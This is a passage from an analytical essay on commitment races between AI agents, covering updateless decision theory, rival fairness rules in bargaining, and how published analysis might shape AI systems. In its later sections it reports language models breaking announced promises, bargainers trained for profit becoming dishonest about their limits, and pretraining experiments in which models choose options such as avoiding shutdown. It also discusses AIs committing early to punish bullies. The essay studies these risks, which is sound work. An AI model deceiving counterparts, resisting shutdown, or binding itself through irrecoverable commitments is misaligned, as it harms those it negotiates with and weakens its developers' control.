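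Revising her plan also gives a normal predictor a way to exploit her. The predictor can foresee that daring will make her consider the new possibility and swerve, so it dares. Alice then gets −1, although she would have got 0 against the same predictor by being closed-minded. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever doing so would let someone exploit her, but in this game she would then always dare, and would crash into any predictor that always dares. Macé and colleagues show that no version of updatelessness can in general both rule out this kind of exploitation and follow the best plan by the revised prior. They prefer to follow the best plan. If Alice had known about both kinds of predictor from the start and thought the kind that always dares was likely enough, she would have chosen to be ready to swerve, and a normal predictor would have exploited that too.

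Kokotajlo has objected that the race then continues in another form. If startling behaviour makes open-minded agents revise their priors, an agent can gain by committing early to something startling. He accepts that changing another agent's prior this way may be harder than giving it new evidence. He thinks updatelessness about evidence might ease the problem somewhat, but doubts that it solves it.

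Macé and colleagues give three reasons why an open-minded agent might also want to become closed-minded. A closed-minded policy may take less computation. The agent may fear that staying open will lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. And other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. This last reason is the same motive that drives the race, and it gets stronger as the agent worries more about being slow.

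Even so, open-mindedness makes a hasty decision less harmful. An agent that expects to correct its omissions later has less to fear from thinking, because when it discovers a new possibility, it can switch to the plan it should have chosen at the start. Open-mindedness may also slightly encourage early commitment. Macé and colleagues say that agents known to be updateless have an advantage in a commitment race. A developer who believed this, and also believed that the agent could correct its omissions later, might be more willing to build an updateless system early.

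### Does an updateless agent need to fear information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who invented a related approach called timeless decision theory, objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as refusing to learn or being terrified of information. In his view, an updateless agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent is willing to accept a loss to punish it just for having learned something.

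Soto agreed, and admitted he had perhaps caricatured updateless agents by calling them scared. An updateless policy can use any amount of information. For example, the policy might be to push the red button if a red light comes on and the blue button if a blue light comes on. The agent can learn that its opponent has thrown away the steering wheel without being forced to swerve.

An agent that hasn't yet become updateless does have something to fear. It knows that it would swerve if it learned of the other driver's commitment, so it would rather not look. According to Yudkowsky's reply, this agent could look safely if it were updateless. This removes its reason to stop learning, but also gives it a reason to become updateless before it learns any more.

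The outcome then depends on the agent's prior at that moment. As Soto answered, the agent must still use that prior to decide in advance which information its actions may depend on. Using more information lets it avoid more crashes but gives others more ways to exploit it. No rule settles this trade-off for every agent regardless of its beliefs. Yudkowsky's defence therefore works well for an agent whose prior already contains a sound view of how others behave. It works much less well for an agent that has thought for only three seconds, which may plan with complete confidence to dare in exactly the cases where it should swerve.

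Two updateless agents can also clash even if neither fears information, because their priors may lead them to incompatible plans that each will carry out. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid this. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most of them could coordinate easily from the start without falling into commitment races. He compares the problem to an AI system playing Go against a copy of itself, which, unlike a human opponent, gets harder to beat as the system improves. More intelligent agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

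A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but learns freely from its own calculations. Thinking would then never disadvantage it, so it would have no reason to commit before it had thought. Soto replied that the line between observation and calculation may not be sharp, although he was willing to assume that superintelligent agents would draw it in the same place. He was more concerned that some agents would refuse the compromise because they could exploit those that kept thinking. The commenter was prepared to accept some such losses. If most agents were too, the compromise would remove much of the reason to commit before thinking, but a single agent that adopted it among exploiters would bear the losses alone.

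### Working out the policy when it is needed

The other main defence is that an updateless agent doesn't need to decide much in advance. It can wait until a situation arises, work out which commitment would have been best to make beforehand, and then act on it. On this view, it gets the benefits of having committed early while using everything it has since learned about how to reason.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends something like an updateless policy. In one example, a near-perfect predictor knows an embarrassing secret and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he does it only if he predicts that the victim will pay. Someone committed to refusing will never receive the threat. The post generalises from such cases to a "great commitment", which is to do whatever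 it would have been good to have committed to. It asks readers to make this commitment as soon as possible, on a count of three, and to work out later what it covers.

At least one published post openly tells its readers to commit at once. The commitment looks modest because it names no demand and no punishment, and the post even says it is good by definition. But "good to have committed to" has no meaning without some beliefs about what others would have done, and in the post's examples the story supplies those beliefs.

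The most extreme example shows how binding the result can be. A man has to choose between a right-hand box that will cover his living room in glitter and a left-hand box in which he can see a live bomb. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there only because he expected the man to choose the glitter. Taking the left-hand box was the best plan beforehand, if the man would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid a few hours of cleaning. In the post, he reaches for the glitter, finds that he can't betray his commitment, and takes the bomb. In the story, he knows exactly how reliable the predictor is. In a real dispute he would have to estimate this, and he would be just as firmly bound if his estimate was wrong.

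Two drivers who have both made the great commitment can still crash in a game of Chicken. Each follows the harmless-sounding rule of doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. If each believes that the other would probably have given way to a committed driver, each concludes that committing to drive straight would have been good, so both drive straight and crash.

Kokotajlo has raised a related difficulty. The agent is supposed to ask what its earlier self would have committed to if it had been as intelligent as the agent is now, so it must decide how much of its present knowledge to give that earlier self. If the earlier self knows that a threat is coming whatever it does, it will commit to giving in, and the rule offers no protection. If the earlier self knows too little, the agent has to follow a plan made in ignorance. Kokotajlo had heard of several ways to decide how much knowledge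 to include, but as far as he could remember, each of them failed.

Waiting also limits whom an agent's policy can influence, because only those who can work out the policy themselves can respond to it. A bully who can't tell what the agent will decide may make the threat anyway. An agent that wants to deter less capable bullies therefore has a reason to settle its policy early and make it easy to read. Working the policy out later removes the need for early commitment mainly when the other side is a very good predictor.

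By the same reasoning, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives human readers little reason to hurry. The post says that nobody has yet predicted people accurately enough for it to matter whether they had made the great commitment. A reader who waited a year would therefore lose very little, unless somebody learned to predict her in the meantime. An AI system could lose more by waiting if its rivals could run copies of it.

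### Which recommendation makes an agent commit sooner

Advising an agent to become updateless can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The agent could follow whatever policy looks best by its current beliefs, or it could follow the policy it would have chosen at the start with a better prior, where it can keep improving that prior as it learns how to reason.

Under the first reading, two copies of an AI system may end up with very different policies if one takes the advice now and the other takes it after a year of study. The first copy has an extra year to influence others, but it must act forever on what it believed before the study. This is closed-minded updatelessness. It brings commitments forward because the agent's prior has already determined all its answers, even if the agent doesn't calculate any of them until much later. An agent that feared losing influence would have a reason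 to choose it before thinking any further.

Under the second reading, the copy that adopts the principle first can use the results of the year's study to correct its prior. The two copies should then end up with similar policies, so the first has much less to lose by adopting it early. Some pressure to hurry remains, because the agent may want to make its policy easy for others to read, or to stop them from exploiting its willingness to revise. Open-minded updatelessness is a partial version of the second reading, since it allows for possibilities the agent had missed but not yet for better principles for setting a prior. Macé and colleagues hope to extend it to cover such principles.

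A recommendation just to "become updateless as soon as possible" leaves the reader to choose between the two. A hurried reader will probably choose the first, because it requires only the beliefs they already have.

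## When agents commit early to different ideas of a fair deal

A rule against bullying looks much safer to adopt early than an updateless policy that covers everything. An agent with this rule asks only for a fair deal and resists anyone who demands more. But it needs a standard for judging which deals are fair, and another agent with equally good intentions may have chosen a different standard.

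### Two formulas for one dispute

In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AGIs end up at war because they committed early to different ideas of a fair deal. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other does the same with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each solution is a formula for picking one of the possible deals. Nash's formula picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky formula gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

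Kokotajlo gives no numbers, so this dispute between Alice and Bob is invented. If they fail to agree, both get 0. Alice can have up to 0.5 while Bob still gets 1. Beyond that, every extra 0.1 for Alice reduces Bob's payoff by 0.2, until Alice has 1 and Bob has 0.

| Formula | Alice gets | Bob gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |

Alice and Bob each have a reasonable argument for the deal they favour. Alice favours Kalai-Smorodinsky because each of them could have gained at most 1, so she thinks they should get the same. She objects that Nash's formula gives Bob his maximum and her only half of hers. Bob favours Nash because moving from her deal to his would raise his payoff by 50% and lower hers by only 25%.

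Suppose each has already bound themselves to refuse anything worse than their own formula gives them. Alice needs at least 2/3, which leaves Bob at most 2/3. Bob needs 1, which leaves Alice at most 0.5. No deal satisfies both, so they get nothing, although either would have preferred the other's formula to no deal. Kokotajlo's AGIs have also bound themselves to punish bullies heavily, so they do even worse.

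Alice and Bob clash because each holds the formula that suits them. If Alice had adopted Nash's formula and Bob the other one, she would have settled for 0.5 and he for 2/3, leaving something over to share. If they had picked different formulas long before knowing what they would argue about, they might clash in about half of such disputes. If they had waited, each could have picked the formula that suited them, which would be worse, but they could also have compared formulas and agreed on one.

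People differ about fairness too. The economics textbook unit *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from CORE Econ, describes experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, and the results suggest that their attitudes to fairness differed from those of a second group. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post also knew of several groups of people who had fallen into lasting mutual punishment over slightly different principles, some of them while trying to apply ideas from this field.

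### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

An agent can make unfair offers unprofitable without refusing all of them. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post, takes a rule from a novel by Yudkowsky and applies it to an ultimatum game with $10. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. The responder gets $4 when it accepts, or about $3.33 on average, while always refusing would bring it nothing. If the proposer demands $7, the responder accepts with a probability below 5/7, by a slightly larger margin. Yudkowsky doesn't intend this as retaliation, since the proposer may have made an honest mistake about what is fair.

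The rule also works in Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose the fair outcome is worth 0 to each driver and A has thrown out the steering wheel. B can swerve with a probability slightly below 10/11, so that A expects slightly less than 0. B then expects about −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for never swerving. If a crash were worth −100 to each driver instead of −10, B would need to go straight only about one time in a hundred.

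Two agents that follow this rule still lose something when they disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks it deserves $6 of the $10. The proposer demands $6, and the responder, who thinks the proposer deserves $4, accepts about two times in three, so on average they lose a third of the money. In Alice and Bob's dispute, if Bob proposes his deal, Alice accepts with a probability just below 2/3, which gives her an expected value of about 0.33 and him about 0.67. If Alice proposes hers, Bob accepts with a probability just below 3/4, and each expects about 0.5. On average they now lose a quarter or a third of the proposed deal, instead of all of it. But if they had only one enormous dispute to settle, they would still have about a one-in-four or one-in-three chance of losing everything.

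Yudkowsky's earlier version, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), doesn't use randomness. An agent accepts an unfair deal as long as the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. If the agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, with its own payoff listed first, and the other side wants (11, 13), it can settle for (10, 11). The other side has gained nothing by insisting, and both do better than the 8 each they would get without a deal. Each side can prepare a series of offers like this, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), and they should usually be able to find a deal both accept.

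In a comment on that post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other side thinks it should get. Alice would get 0.5 and Bob 2/3, with certainty, which is better for both than either random result. But Bob's payoff would no longer depend on what he claimed, so he could say that Alice deserved only 0.1 without losing anything. Another commenter therefore wanted to keep at least a tiny penalty, to restrain agents that would hurt Alice whenever it did them no harm.

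A responder who uses any of these rules has to know what the deal is worth to the other side. Yudkowsky warned that this includes knowing the other side's opportunities elsewhere. A proposer who could repeat the $6 demand to someone else after a refusal would lose very little by making it.

The rules also don't specify what is fair. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome, and *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes his idea, starts by giving each player its own "fair set" of outcomes. A responder who believed she deserved $9 of the $10 could follow the refusal rule and still reject an equal split four times in five.

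*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes a rare case of a reader acting on this sort of advice. Its author told their boss that the chance of staying at the company would be 100% after the best performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after the worst. The rating was average, so the author rolled a ten-sided die, got a six and stayed. Published theory had prompted a real commitment, though a mild one. One commenter warned that in most workplaces the author would have lost the trust of colleagues.

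### Would rational agents race at all?

Replying to Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky said that commitment races happen only between agents that behave stupidly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. He would apply his refusal rule to a $6 demand whether or not the other side had committed first. This bears on whether advice makes agents hurry, because an agent has no reason to commit first if its counterpart will respond the same way regardless.

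Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of the name "rational" would probably handle these cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would do so. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, and Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and others seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. He found it plausible that the solution would be everyone trying to win the race as cleverly as they could, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky then accepted that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have.

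In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni examines the advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness, which he calls the "Fair Policy". He argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the counterpart chooses its own policy as a best response. He finds neither plausible. An agent following the Fair Policy deliberately avoids adjusting to the other side's demand to avoid being exploited. The other side may do the same, and commit to a large demand in the hope that most agents will give in.

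DiGiovanni also sees no strong reason to expect AGIs to converge on decision procedures similar enough to produce compatible demands. Two systems could share a decision theory and still model a dispute differently or notice different evidence.

Even the 2013 scheme of successively worse offers may fail to attract both sides. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down from a fight. It reasons that if it joins the scheme, Friendly will no longer fear a damaging conflict and will demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins. But Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which is harder than verifying most commitments.

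Soto raised a related objection, that the other side can turn the rule against the agent using it. Suppose Alice thinks $5 each is fair, and Bob thinks he deserves $6. Bob can commit to finding out what Alice considers fair and punishing her more the further it is from his own figure. Alice's best response is then to adopt Bob's figure, but she was relying on the same reasoning to make Bob adopt hers. Whether either of them should give way depends on how likely each thinks the other is to do so.

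Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't compete to be one step more sophisticated than each other. He said he would refuse every offer below $9 from an opponent stupid enough to play that way, however sophisticated it became. Soto replied that Yudkowsky would also lose the $1 he had turned down. He added that Yudkowsky's principle of never rewarding such sophistication is itself a higher-level idea of fairness that other superintelligences might not share. A young superintelligence that thought most others were simulating it and adapting to it would have a reason to be stubborn.

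Kokotajlo accepted in an exchange with DiGiovanni that an agent that never gives in to threats can still be badly hurt, as Parfit's threat-ignorer was. DiGiovanni added that an agent that carries out such a threat may not have been stupid, since the commitment may have looked profitable when the agent made it. He expects these commitments to be rare, because he thinks only agents with extreme values and little to lose would want to make them.

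Yudkowsky has a good argument that an agent can avoid rewarding whoever commits first. But two agents who both do this won't necessarily have compatible ideas of fairness, and Soto and DiGiovanni give good reasons to doubt that they will.

### Punishing overlapping claims a little at a time

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a rule to limit the damage when both sides commit without seeing each other's claims. In its main example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each starts with 50% and loses 1% of the pie, leaving 49%. Both are now 2% short, so each destroys another 1% of the pie from the other's share, and so on in shrinking steps until each has 47%.

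The further punishment is meant to deter greedy claims. Without it, an agent that claimed 70% would get 70% from anyone who had asked for only 30%, and otherwise the same 49% as if it had claimed less. Armstrong's suggestion has the same weakness. With the further punishment, a claim of 70% against a claim of 50% leaves the greedy side with 30% and the fair-minded side with 10%. Compared with an even split, the greedy side loses 20 points, but the fair-minded side loses 40.

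The next table shows how much of a resource is lost when both sides claim the same share of it. The figures for Yudkowsky's rule are averages for the case where one side proposes and the other responds.

| Each side claims | Rigid demands | Yudkowsky's refusal rule | Graded punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | All | 4% | 6% |
| 55% | All | 18% | 30% |
| 60% | All | 33% | 60% |
| 70% | All | 57% | All |

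Both softer rules work well for small disagreements. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, where the two successors each demand 60%, graded punishment would leave each with 20%.

The April 2025 post's author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its rule and yield to any opponent that had bound itself to an ultimatum before it could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception can't have encouraged those opponents. But if agents generally add it, agents that blindly issue ultimatums win after all, and the race may return. In a later comment on DiGiovanni's 2026 model, the author recommended graded punishment again but disowned the rest of the post. Graded punishment can still make a clash less damaging, even though the argument that agents needn't race has failed.

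### What makes an early rule more or less destructive

A softer rule does less damage in each clash but may invite more clashes. Suppose an agent is choosing between claiming 50% and 60%, and its counterparts claim either 50% or 40%. If overlapping claims destroy everything, claiming 60% pays only when more than five counterparts in six claim 40%. Under graded punishment, the greedy agent still gets 40% from a clash, so claiming 60% pays when more than half of them do. (This ignores how the agents divide anything that nobody claims.)

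Yudkowsky's refusal rule has a similar problem, because it leaves a greedy proposer only slightly worse off. If one responder in ten accepts any offer, a $6 demand becomes profitable again unless the others lower their acceptance rate from about 83% to about 81%. If half accept any offer, the others must lower theirs to about 67%. An agent that fixes its probabilities early has to guess how many others will accept any offer.

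Committing to punish the other side is more dangerous than committing only to refuse its deals. If Alice and Bob only refuse each other's deals, they each get what they would have had without a deal. Kokotajlo's AGIs fight a war because they have committed to doing harm. Yudkowsky says that he doesn't look for ways to hurt people who demand $6.

How much an agent decides when it adopts the rule also matters. Alice and Bob could both have committed early to refusing unfair deals only some of the time, and chosen a formula later, once they could compare their reasons. Kokotajlo suggests something similar for an agent with a built-in test for whether others are exploiting it. The agent could improve the test through moral reasoning, while applying the current test to that reasoning so that nobody could persuade it to drop its defences. But if it revises its idea of fairness too readily, others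 can gain by holding out until it does.

DiGiovanni would advise developers against training an early AGI to follow the Fair Policy without other safeguards. He would rather leave the choice of bargaining strategy mostly to smarter AI systems. He would want people to first make sure that something like safe Pareto improvements is in place, since these don't require the two sides to agree on what is fair.

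## How published analysis could reach developers and AI systems

Both DiGiovanni's advice to developers and bad arguments for committing first could reach an AI system through the people who train it, the text it learns from, or material it comes across while working. Recent experiments give some idea of how much such material can change what language models do, but none used texts about commitment races.

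### Developers who read the research

AI companies already make some use of work on decision theory. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the company's tests of the model, included results on a set of decision-theory questions that outside researchers had written. Some of those researchers commented on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the card on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that the entire point of their career was to make decision theory go well in AI systems. Another commenter offered $256 for a version of the questions that covered one more theory and promised to show it to "the relevant team", presumably at Anthropic.

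Research on decision theory can reach a developer quickly, and some researchers want it to. In this case Anthropic adopted a test, not a policy to train into the model. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hopes to influence decisions more directly. It plans to write a short case for preserving the option of safe Pareto improvements, aimed at technical staff who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments but may not know the relevant game theory. Researchers have also tried giving language models surrogate goals, added goals meant to draw threats away from what people value.

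A developer who took away only part of the argument could do some harm. One line in a developer's specification for how a model should behave can affect every copy of that model. Suppose a developer reads that agents who give in attract threats, and adds the rule "never reward a threat". The copies then need some way to tell a threat from a hard bargain, and another company's models may draw the line elsewhere, as Alice and Bob did with their two formulas. The developer can change the rule when it causes trouble, unless a copy has already signed a contract or built a successor bound by it.

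### Text absorbed in pretraining

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining). Its developer then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If the pretraining text describes AI systems behaving badly, the model might learn to predict bad behaviour from an AI assistant and then produce it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

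- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- The filtered model read the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the documents.
- Two more models read the unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents showed AI systems choosing a misaligned action, meaning one that conflicts with what their developers want. For the other, they showed AI systems choosing the aligned action.

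Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option always offered something useful to an AI with its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources. For every one of those, there were about 2,800 invented documents of each sort covering similar situations. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

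| Model | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which also appeared in scenarios they did not cover. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by six points on the scenarios they covered and had no effect on the others.

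Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI now chose it slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. They also report that some other ways of adding the bad examples caused increases in misalignment that lasted through post-training.

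These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two options in a single reply is very different from conducting a negotiation. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The experiment makes it more plausible that reading about commitment races could affect a model, but several differences make it hard to say how much. The added documents described AI systems acting in a certain way and explained why. Most writing on commitment races argues about what agents have reason to do, and much of it warns against committing early. The closest match is probably the story of two AGIs that rewrite themselves to punish bullies and end up at war, but it makes early commitment look like a mistake.

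The added documents also contained far more text than the literature on commitment races probably does. They came to roughly 5 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. If that literature ran to a thousand documents of 5,000 tokens each, which is probably generous, it would total 5 million tokens, a thousandth as much. A developer could repeat it many times in training, but would have to do so deliberately.

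The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models is more concerning, because ordinary writing about AI apparently raised the misaligned rate from 31% to 45%. Some of that writing was technical AI safety research, but the blocklist also removed science fiction about evil robots and most other mentions of AI, so the result does not show how much the research contributed.

The bad examples did not affect the textbook scenarios, which suggests that a text about commitment races would not make a model rash in general. The text might still influence a model in situations much like the ones it describes, such as a dispute with another AI system that can verify its commitments. A premature commitment would do the most damage in those situations.

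If the results for aligned AI carry over, adding good examples to training data may help more than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples behind those results showed an AI considering a misaligned action and then rejecting it. A similar document might show a system noticing that it could gain by committing first, then waiting until it knew more. CLR's idea of adding good material on safe Pareto improvements to training data is similar. But good examples may be harder to write for commitment than for deception, because most people can tell whether an AI should deceive its developers, while even people who study commitment are often unsure when an AI should commit.

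### Material a system meets while working

While negotiating, an AI agent that can search the web may find an essay on commitment races, or its user may paste one into its instructions. This could have a stronger effect than a few documents among the billions in its training data, because the essay is in the model's context when it chooses.

A single sentence can reverse what some models do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar they were to the other player in a game. The main game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models with similarity scores from 0% to 100%, sampling each decision ten times.

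Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came by a score of 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, when it did so 70% of the time, and went back to defecting at higher scores. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and two responded even to random scores.

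The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was self-interested. They often wrote that a similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was better for them, and they seldom mentioned the total payoff. A model that responds to arguments about its own interest might also respond to the argument that committing first is to its advantage. But GPT-5.4 mini's results show that a text can greatly change one model's behaviour and still have no effect on another model.

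Kundu and colleagues also tried Chicken, where the similarity scores mattered mostly when they were low. The payoffs used earlier show why this could happen. Suppose a driver thinks the other will make the same choice with probability X and the opposite choice otherwise. Driving straight is then worth 1 − 11X on average and swerving is worth X − 1, so swerving is better when X is above 1/6. Raising X further only strengthens the case for swerving. An agent that reasoned this way would not throw out its steering wheel against a close copy of itself, because the copy would probably throw out its wheel too.

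Someone else may also choose what the system reads. A counterpart that has already committed gains if the system believes a second commitment would be disastrous, while one that is slow to commit gains if the system stops to think. Either could send the system an accurate essay that supports the conclusion the counterpart wants. A model that changes its strategy because of random noise would judge such material poorly.

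No known experiment measures how texts about commitment races affect a model's behaviour, whether in training or in a prompt, but much of what researchers would need for one already exists. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts which tell a model that its counterpart has signed a binding, independently verified contract to take some action, with damages for breaking it. Other prompts report only a message about the counterpart's intentions. Researchers could first give the model one of three texts: one that explains only the advantage of moving first, one that adds the danger of a crash, or an unrelated text of the same length. They could then test whether the model yields to a counterpart that has signed a contract, and whether it tries to sign one of its own before checking for others.

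### How language models bargain and keep promises

How a text affects a model also depends on how the model bargains without it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five models bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, set so that a deal was always possible. If they didn't agree within six rounds, both got nothing. Each model played 320 games, which varied in whether each side knew the other's limit.

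The AI negotiators reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every version of the experiment. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side did worse, although game theory predicts it should do better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers who did not know the seller's limit took about 70% of the gains from trade, while the sellers, who knew both limits, took 29%. With GPT-5.5, the split was 59% to 41%. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed side tended to concede towards an ambitious offer from the less informed side.

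This is similar to Poulsen's experiment, in which players gained by refusing to see the other player's demand. It also suggests that a counterpart could easily exploit these models by committing early, since they conceded to one that had only opened with a bold offer. An agent that learned this would have more reason to commit first.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained models with rewards for bargaining profit. The trained models got better deals but became less honest about their limits. When buyer and seller trained together, they became aggressive, and sellers did better than buyers. Total gains were lower than before training, which means that more negotiations failed, because any deal in this game produces the full gains from trade. Rewarding profit can therefore produce bargaining so hard that more negotiations fail, even if the developer provides no text on the advantages of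 commitment.

None of these bargainers could bind itself, and a language model's promise alone may be weak evidence of what it will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models played six one-shot games in which each player made a public announcement of its move, written by the experimenters, and then chose in private. The models often broke the announcement when they could gain by it. A model might treat a promise it wrote itself as more binding, though the experimenters thought this unlikely. If they are right, a model that announces "I will never accept less than 60%" has not made the kind of commitment that matters in a race. For that, it would need a contract, a change to its code, or a successor that it could not recall.

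Models from different companies may also respond differently to the same analysis. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several providers and generations in games including ordinary Chicken, a version with a larger penalty for crashing, and one where players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens. It reports that the models have become more alike in how they compete than in how they cooperate. A test on one company's model would therefore not establish how analysis of commitment races affects the others.

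### What language models think about decision theory

A model's views on decision theory may affect whether it sees any point in holding back. The standard test of those views is Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes in its usual form. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. An accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both.

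Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should take only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is inside. EDT favors this choice as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should take both boxes, since her choice can't change what is already in them. In Chicken against a near copy, an agent that follows EDT, unlike one that follows CDT, counts its own decision to throw out the wheel as evidence that the copy is doing the same.

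Kundu and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.7, more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT. They credit Caspar Oesterheld and others, who used questions about problems like Newcomb's, with first establishing this trend in 2025. On its own, the trend might mean that future models will be more reluctant to commit against opponents that resemble them.

But these questions hardly measure whether a model is updateless, which matters more for commitment races. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, one of the researchers explained that EDT agrees on nearly all of them with functional decision theory, which usually gives updateless advice. So the trend could equally be towards functional decision theory. Only a few questions, such as counterfactual mugging, separate EDT from updateless theories. Excluding questions that also tested other attitudes, Opus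 4.7 gave the EDT answer less than full support on 17 questions, and updateless theories clearly recommend a different answer on only two of those. The researchers were tentatively planning to add questions to measure updatelessness separately.

A clear trend among models also does not show that an AI system would correct a mistaken view as it became more capable. CLR cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting. This is plausible because an agent must judge a new decision theory by the one it already has. A player who takes both boxes can see that those who take one get rich, but she can reply that their boxes were already full and she would have gained nothing by leaving the $1,000.

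Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency*, notes that EDT and CDT each recommend that an agent switch to a slightly different theory. For example, a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem gains by becoming a one-boxer if the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, but sees no gain in changing if the predictor did so yesterday. The theory an agent ends up with therefore depends on its original theory and on when it switched, so two such agents may end up with different theories.

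The trend towards EDT is across separately trained models, so it does not contradict this. More capable models may lean towards EDT because they reason better about Newcomb's problem, or because they have absorbed more of what people write about it online, where many of the people most interested in AI favour taking one box. If the second explanation is right, published analysis has already influenced models' views. CLR worries that the attitudes of early AI systems, or of the people who build them, could shape what later systems have reason to do, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

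### Would AI systems find the idea unaided?

A capable AI system may not need anyone to tell it that moving first can be an advantage. The idea appears in Schelling's 1960 book and in many accounts of the game of Chicken, so training data drawn broadly from human writing probably includes it. Removing every post about commitment races from the training data would not remove these other sources.

Agents can also learn to use commitments by trial and error. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by rewarding them for their own success, without giving them any texts to read. In each round, every agent proposed an action for itself, saw the other proposals, and decided whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan was binding only if all the agents committed. Otherwise, each chose its action freely. The agents learned to cooperate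 this way, and did better than agents trained by several other methods.

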